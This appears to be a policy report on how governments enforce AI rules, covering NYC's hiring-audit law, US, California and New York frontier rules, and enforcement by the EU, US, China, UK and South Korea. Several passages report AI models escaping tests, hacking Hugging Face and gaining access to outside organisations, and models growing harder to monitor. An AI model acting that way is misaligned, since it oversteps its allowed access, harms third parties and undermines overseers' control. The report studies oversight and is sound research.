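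For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit report.

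The other 95 percent did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a report may use no such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the software it uses. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the software's score alone, give the score more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can stay outside the law by having human managers play the main part in decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

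Employers also had a reason to hide bad results, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall short of that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it.

Frontier AI rules based on computing thresholds leave companies less room to exempt themselves than the New York law does. A developer can calculate whether it used more than 10^25 operations, but only the employer knows whether a score counted for more than an interview. Audits of frontier models could still share another weakness of the New York law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes how the city's rules leave open how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret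 it.

### Why the city found so few violations

The department relied mainly on complaints, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to know that software made the decision, let alone whether the law covered it. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports a total of two complaints in two years.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The comptroller's staff had made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and 75 percent never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

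The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Neither review could have caught the worst offenders, companies that published no audit, because all 32 had published one.

When violations are unlikely to be detected, the expected fine is small. The law allows up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. If an employer had a 1 percent chance of paying the full amount, its expected cost would be about $5,500 a year. A lawyer might reasonably advise the employer that publishing a bad impact ratio was a bigger risk than the fine.

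The department blamed a lack of resources. According to Hearing Hearings, an unofficial summary of a public hearing, it had only about 40 enforcement lawyers for all the laws it enforces. But the same summary reports 1,230 investigations in a year and a $38.9 million settlement with Starbucks over violations of workers' scheduling rights, so the department could take on a large company when the violation was of a familiar kind.

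A lack of specialist skill also explains only part of the failure. The city's technology office could have helped review the audits, but the department did not consult it on possible violations or use its own enforcement workbook.

The department may also have had the power to investigate on its own initiative, though it seldom did so. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no such power, but the comptroller concluded that it could. In its reply to the audit, the department accepted 10 of 13 recommendations in full, including better routing of complaints and more use of outside expertise. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to research why it received so few complaints. It saw no evidence of widespread violations, but its methods were unlikely to find any.

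The department's priorities may now be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement in several areas, including algorithmic decisions. But the early emphasis has been on prices and subscriptions, so it is too soon to say whether the department will enforce Local Law 144 more strictly.

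### The federal compute-reporting rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter and answer questions about their safety tests and the security of their models' weights. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the order the same day.

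Some agencies were already short of money and expertise for their work under the order. Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024) reported that agencies had permission to hire more AI experts but struggled to attract engineers from Silicon Valley. A policy expert at the Federation of American Scientists accused the White House and Congress of neglecting NIST, the federal standards institute, for years before giving it work under the order. These shortages might eventually have weakened compute reporting too, but a change of president ended it first, much as an election stopped Denmark's bill on AI supervision.

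The department took more than ten months to propose the rule, but working faster would probably have preserved it only a little longer. A final rule would have been harder to undo, because revoking the order would not by itself have repealed it. The new administration could still have withdrawn the rule or declined to enforce it.

### Frontier laws in California and New York

State governments have gone further than the federal government in writing frontier AI rules into law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

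California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and it protects employees who report dangers. That protection gives California a better chance of learning about violations than New York City had under its hiring law, because a developer's staff know far more about its models than job applicants know about an employer's software. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is a very small sum for a frontier developer.

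New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. The version Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 sets up an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

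New York's record with its own AI systems is mixed. Government Technology reports that the state comptroller found "insufficient central guidance and oversight" of how state agencies used AI between 2019 and 2024. These problems were in agencies that use AI rather than in the financial regulator, so they are weak evidence of how the new office will perform.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no figures for how many people in either state work on enforcing these laws, and no penalty under SB 53. California may be investigating in private, or may have found nothing to punish in the law's first eleven months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the state is still working out how to apply the law, and argues that its choices will affect AI governance well beyond California.

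In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law as signed, losing control of a model is a reportable incident in itself only if it causes death or injury, which a website break-in usually does not. More investigators in the attorney general's office would have made no difference, because the weakness was in the law's design.

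The narrow wording was partly a political choice. According to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53, and legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked for a stronger law after the hack. This suggests that developers' resistance to a rule can fade, at least after an embarrassing failure.

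### Which causes could the score capture?

One way to separate the four causes is to ask what would have prevented each failure. SB 53 would have covered the Hugging Face hack only if the law had been worded differently, while saving the federal reporting rule would have required a different political decision.

The failure to carry out Local Law 144 has no single cause. A broader definition would have covered more employers, and more lawyers could have investigated more of them. Specialists could have caught more of the 17 potential violations in the published audits. A commissioner who cared about the law could have told staff to look for employers that had published nothing.

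| Cause of failure | Could a government effectiveness score capture it? |
|---|---|
| Design of the rule | Hardly. The score mainly covers administration and public services, while legislators decide what a law covers. |
| Resources | Partly. Well-run states tend to fund and staff their agencies better, but the score does not show which agency goes short. |
| Specialist skill | Hardly. None of the World Bank's sources ask about AI, and a good civil service may employ nobody who can test a model. |
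| Political will | No. A capable government can revoke a rule as easily as it can enforce one. |

The misrouted calls in New York fit none of these causes well. Sending a complaint to the right department takes little money, no knowledge of AI and no new law. It is ordinary administration, which government effectiveness is meant to measure. A national average can't reveal a fault in one city's hotline, but if such faults are more common in countries with low scores, the score should still help predict them in comparisons between countries.

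Resources are also hard to separate from political will, because politicians who dislike a rule can keep it but refuse to fund its enforcement. If an AI regulator has only four employees, the government of a poor country may lack the money to hire more, while that of a rich country has more likely chosen not to. A high effectiveness score would make that choice harder to foresee.

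## Which governments have made frontier developers comply?

The United States has taken the most forceful action against a frontier developer. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again 19 days later. China requires developers to register before they offer a model to the public. The EU has demanded information from developers, but by early December it had not opened a formal case against any of them. The United Kingdom tests frontier models with the companies' consent. South Korea has a frontier law but has suspended the fines under it. A government's leverage over developers fits this pattern better than the quality of its administration does, though neither explains when a government decides to act.

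| Government | Legal power | Practical leverage | Specialist staff | Enforced by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Can demand documents and model access, restrict sales and impose fines | Large market, but few frontier developers | About 40 in the AI Office's safety unit | Information requests, no formal case |
| United States | Export controls, but no federal frontier statute | Home to most frontier developers and leading chip designers | A federal testing centre that relies on voluntary agreements | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models |
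| China | Registration before public release | Home to most of the other frontier developers | No public figure | Registration of hundreds of services |
| United Kingdom | No frontier statute | Google DeepMind's headquarters, mid-sized market | More than 100 technical staff | Tests by consent |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Mid-sized market, makers of memory chips | A small safety institute | No fines due before January 2027 |

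### The European Union

The AI Office began enforcing the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand documents, test models and require changes. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

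The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which governs access to models, also sets the procedure for fines. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens formal proceedings. A company has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a violation ends. The lack of a fine after four months is therefore weak evidence that the Office is failing.

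Reports differ on how many people do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 as the size of the evaluation unit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the AI Office had 145 staff, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds. The differences probably come from the dates and from who counts as working on evaluation. The figure of 36 is about right for one unit, but it leaves out the lawyers who would also work on a case.

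Even 40 safety specialists are few for the task. The Office has roughly one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had counted above the EU's threshold by mid-2025. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants stricter enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which would increase the Office's staff by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

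The Office has also had trouble hiring. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the Office's staff had left for the UK's testing institute that year. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, found that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement of the AI Act.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their heavier duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

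OpenAI and Anthropic have received the closest attention, because of the Hugging Face hack and a similar case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

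According to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies for more information in November: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts had held a special meeting on these subjects on 9 October (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

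The Commission may open formal investigations next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The cases could fail on a point of law, however skilled the investigators are, because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the hacks happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A company might also find it harder to rely on the exemption if it was testing a model it had already released. California had a similar problem because its frontier law did not cover the Hugging Face hack.

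The Office also relies heavily on what developers tell it. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still partly define what counts as safe and need not disclose choices such as when to stop testing. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several non-profits and two members of the European Parliament ask for the EU to be able to check developers' claims about computing and test results, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies. Until the Office checks more for itself, it cannot tell from a complete reply whether a developer's answers are true.

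The EU's main leverage is its market. The EU also has leverage over the chip supply, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the Dutch government, rather than the EU's AI Office, decides on export licences for those machines.

A government that uses its market as leverage risks political retaliation. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Even with a strong case against an American developer, the AI Office might therefore face pressure from European governments to settle for a small penalty.

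The World Bank scores the government effectiveness of countries and territories, so the European Commission has no score. Each member state's score describes its own administration, so Belgium's score does not measure the Commission's effectiveness, even though the Commission has its offices in Brussels.

### The United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. The voluntary framework in President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the structure for workable regulation but should have made it mandatory. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts that companies would gain enough from taking part.

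On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. An online model has users in many countries, so a licence requirement can affect the whole service. Once the department has shown it will use this power, a developer has good reason to accept nominally voluntary testing.

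The speed of the withdrawal is weak evidence of administrative quality. In 2024 the same department took more than ten months just to propose its rule on compute reporting. It moved faster in 2026 because it already had export powers and an administration willing to use them.

It also avoided much of the work that makes licensing hard, such as publishing criteria that companies can apply and courts can review. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The government had still not published its framework in October. Conner lists basic questions this leaves open, including which models the framework covers.

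The episode is strong evidence that the United States can stop a release, but only weak evidence that it can tell which releases to stop. Nobody outside the government can check whether the two Anthropic models were dangerous enough to justify the withdrawal, or whether anything about them had changed by July. Officials may sometimes have to act before anyone has agreed on criteria, especially if a model is dangerous, and that is a fair argument for having an emergency power.

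Developers seem to dislike the uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that the vetting plans had made some in the industry wish for regulation like President Biden's. A company can plan around a published threshold much more easily than around an official's unpublished judgement.

American leverage is weakest over models whose weights are public, since no government can recall the copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can reduce these models' risks only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

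### China

China's registration requirement is older than any comparable rule from the other four governments. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. If a generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice this covers the main chatbots.

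This is close to licensing, but it largely concerns a model's output. A 2024 technical standard directs companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The bank includes questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of those the testers pick. The first risk listed in the standard is content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of personal rights.

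The standard gives Chinese officials an accepted method with a pass mark, which other licensing authorities lack. It is much easier to check whether a chatbot refuses to discuss a banned subject than whether it could escape from a test or help someone build a weapon. A smooth registration process therefore doesn't show that China could license frontier models equally well on the basis of catastrophic risk.

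The measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a very powerful model and use it internally without registering it as a public service. This gap resembles the EU's research exemption, and it matters more as companies use unreleased models for more of their work.

China has great leverage over its own developers because their headquarters, staff and many of their data centres are within its jurisdiction. It has much less leverage over American developers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the government cannot threaten to exclude them from its market.

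The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of registered services, so outsiders can see that developers take part. But the lists leave out failed applications, test results and changes that officials asked for, so they don't show how demanding the process is. A list of 500 approved services would look the same whether officials had received 510 applications or 2,000, though registration would be close to a formality in the first case and a serious barrier in the second.

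### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute began with a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled them saying that AI was advancing surprisingly fast. The government announced the institute that November.

The institute has more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The AI Office's safety unit has fewer than half as many people. The institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office, according to Transformer. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that its structure freed it from much of the usual government bureaucracy.

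Britain's AI Security Institute has no statute to enforce, so it can ask a developer for access to a model but cannot demand access, fine a company that refuses or stop a release. Developers have often cooperated. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Companies have their own reasons to agree to government testing. The testers have security expertise that a developer may lack, and a favourable result is good publicity. Refusing could also make Parliament more likely to pass a law. The United Kingdom's influence resembles soft power, since it gets what it wants by being useful and well regarded.

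A developer's consent is least reliable when a test matters most. If the institute found a serious fault a week before a release that would earn a developer $100 million a month, the developer might still fix it, because a disaster would cost more than a delay. But if the developer disagreed about the danger, the institute could only try to persuade it or warn ministers. The government has more influence over Google DeepMind than over the other developers because DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company could move some of the work abroad.

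### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the science ministry. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the example model, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, would fall under the EU's heaviest duties but not South Korea's. Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea must appoint a local representative.

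The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which is tiny for a frontier developer. The ministry has promised at least a year without fines and said it would investigate only in exceptional cases during that period. An absence of penalties by December 2026 is therefore no evidence either way about whether the ministry can detect a violation.

The grace period could be sensible, because companies need time to learn new duties and South Korea wants its own AI industry to grow. The ministry also needs time to build expertise, since the country's AI Safety Institute opened only in November 2024, with plans for about 30 staff. But the government may equally have been reluctant to burden the companies, and the grace period alone is not enough to tell which motive was stronger.

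South Korea has leverage beyond its fines, because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. But to cut off an American developer, the government would have to cut off the chip companies that supply it, such as Nvidia. It is unlikely to do that over a missing risk report, given the great cost to South Korean exporters.

### Does leverage explain who can act?

In the vaccine analogy, having leverage over a developer corresponds to obtaining vaccines. The strongest evidence that leverage matters is the contrast between the United States and South Korea. The United States stopped two models without a frontier statute, while South Korea has a statute but little power to make a foreign developer obey it. A government with enough leverage can find an existing law to use, but passing a new law does not bring a developer's headquarters or data centres into the country.

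The other three cases fit fairly well. China regulates the developers within its borders but not those in California. The EU hosts few frontier developers, but OpenAI and Anthropic valued its market enough to answer its questions. The United Kingdom has a smaller market and depends on developers' consent.

The timing is harder to explain. The companies had not moved between January 2025, when the United States revoked the federal reporting order, and June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its models, so it had much the same leverage over them on both dates. The administration's aims had changed, perhaps because models had become more dangerous. Those aims may change again, since Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to the *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises.

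Companies also cooperate with authorities that have little power over them. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model before the AI Office had any power to demand it. The UK's institute has also obtained access through voluntary cooperation. A government may need little leverage as long as it and the developer want the same thing.

The leverage a government needs depends on what it asks for. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and an age check. In February 2025, DeepSeek took its app off South Korean app stores at the privacy regulator's urging, then restored it in April after revising its privacy terms.

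Those changes were cheap and affected a product that people in Italy and South Korea could see. It would be harder for either country to make a foreign company delay a training run. The delay might cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, and the training happens where their inspectors have no right of entry. Even a mid-sized market can therefore be enough to enforce a modest condition on sales, but control over training belongs mainly to the states that host the developers, the chips or the data centres.

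### Does effectiveness explain how well they act?

The AI Office offers the best evidence that good administration helps. It had its procedures, complaint tools and questions ready within weeks of getting its powers, and it noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents fell short. A disorganised authority with the same market leverage could have failed to do either. But the Commission has no government effectiveness score, so its performance cannot show whether that score predicts enforcement.

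The United Kingdom is the best available evidence that government effectiveness scores predict which states can enforce frontier AI rules. It has a professional civil service and built one of the world's strongest government testing teams within a few years. On this view, a well-run state is better at recognising what it lacks, finding the money and protecting specialists from interference.

Hogarth's account suggests the opposite. If the institute succeeded because it escaped much of the ordinary bureaucracy, a score for that bureaucracy would be a poor guide to the institute's skill. The two accounts are compatible, since a weak state might have failed to protect such an unusual body. But a forecaster with only the score could not have known that the United Kingdom would create one, or that the AI Office would struggle to hire.

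The American case shows even more clearly that enforcement can change while the effectiveness score stays about the same. The United States went from abandoning its federal reporting rule to blocking individual models in about 17 months, and its score can hardly have changed in that time. China scores lower than the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but its registration system has run for more than three years. Nobody can rank China's performance against the others', though, because it is unclear what counts as enforcing well. The United States acted fastest, the EU has the most transparent procedure, and the United Kingdom probably has the most skilled testers.

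Five cases are too few to estimate statistically how much leverage or effectiveness matters. By the formula used for the 27 EU states, with five cases, only a correlation of about 0.96 or more could be reliably detected. Only four of the five have a government effectiveness score, which raises that threshold to about 0.99. Even if those four scores ranked the governments in exactly the same order as some measure of enforcement, chance alone would produce such a match 1 time in 24. A regression on leverage, effectiveness and political will would have four unknowns, counting the constant, and only four observations, so it would fit the data perfectly whether or not any of the three mattered.

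The United States shows that a government can stop a release without a frontier statute, and the United Kingdom shows that a government can assemble expert testers without legal power over developers. One clear case is enough to establish that each is possible, but not how often other governments could do the same.

### Can smaller states rely on others' tests?

The economic case for sharing tests is strong. A country of five million people would need about as many specialists as the EU to examine every frontier model, because the models are the same, but the EU could spread the cost over ninety times as many people. If the British institute has already tested a model for dangerous cyber abilities, a team in New Zealand might add little by repeating the work.

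Governments already rely on outside assessments of medicines. During the pandemic, many countries used the World Health Organization's emergency assessments of vaccines instead of repeating the whole review. *Looking ahead* (2025) proposes similar arrangements for AI between the EU AI Office and the British institute, which could share testing tools, agree on who evaluates which systems, run joint tests after release or recognise each other's results. The British institute has also become a template for other countries, as the Australian policy researcher Olivia Shen told The Star.

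A state that relies on another country's model tests needs the tester to share its results and the developer's home government to allow the tester access. Conner raises the possibility that the unpublished American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and every country that relies on its tests would lose those results. A small state should therefore find out whether it would still receive results during a dispute with the United States.

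A test also covers only what its designers chose to examine. A model that refuses dangerous requests when British evaluators test it in English may still answer the same requests in Amharic. A small state could fill this gap without a large laboratory by employing a few specialists to test models in local languages and for local risks, and to judge whether a foreign report can be trusted.

Knowing about a fault does not give a small state the power to make a developer fix it, but the state can still act on test results as a customer. If a borrowed test shows that a model leaks confidential data, the health ministry can refuse to buy it and tell hospitals to stop using it. This requires a competent purchasing office and hospitals that follow instructions. Both are much closer to what government effectiveness measures than the ability to inspect a data centre abroad is.
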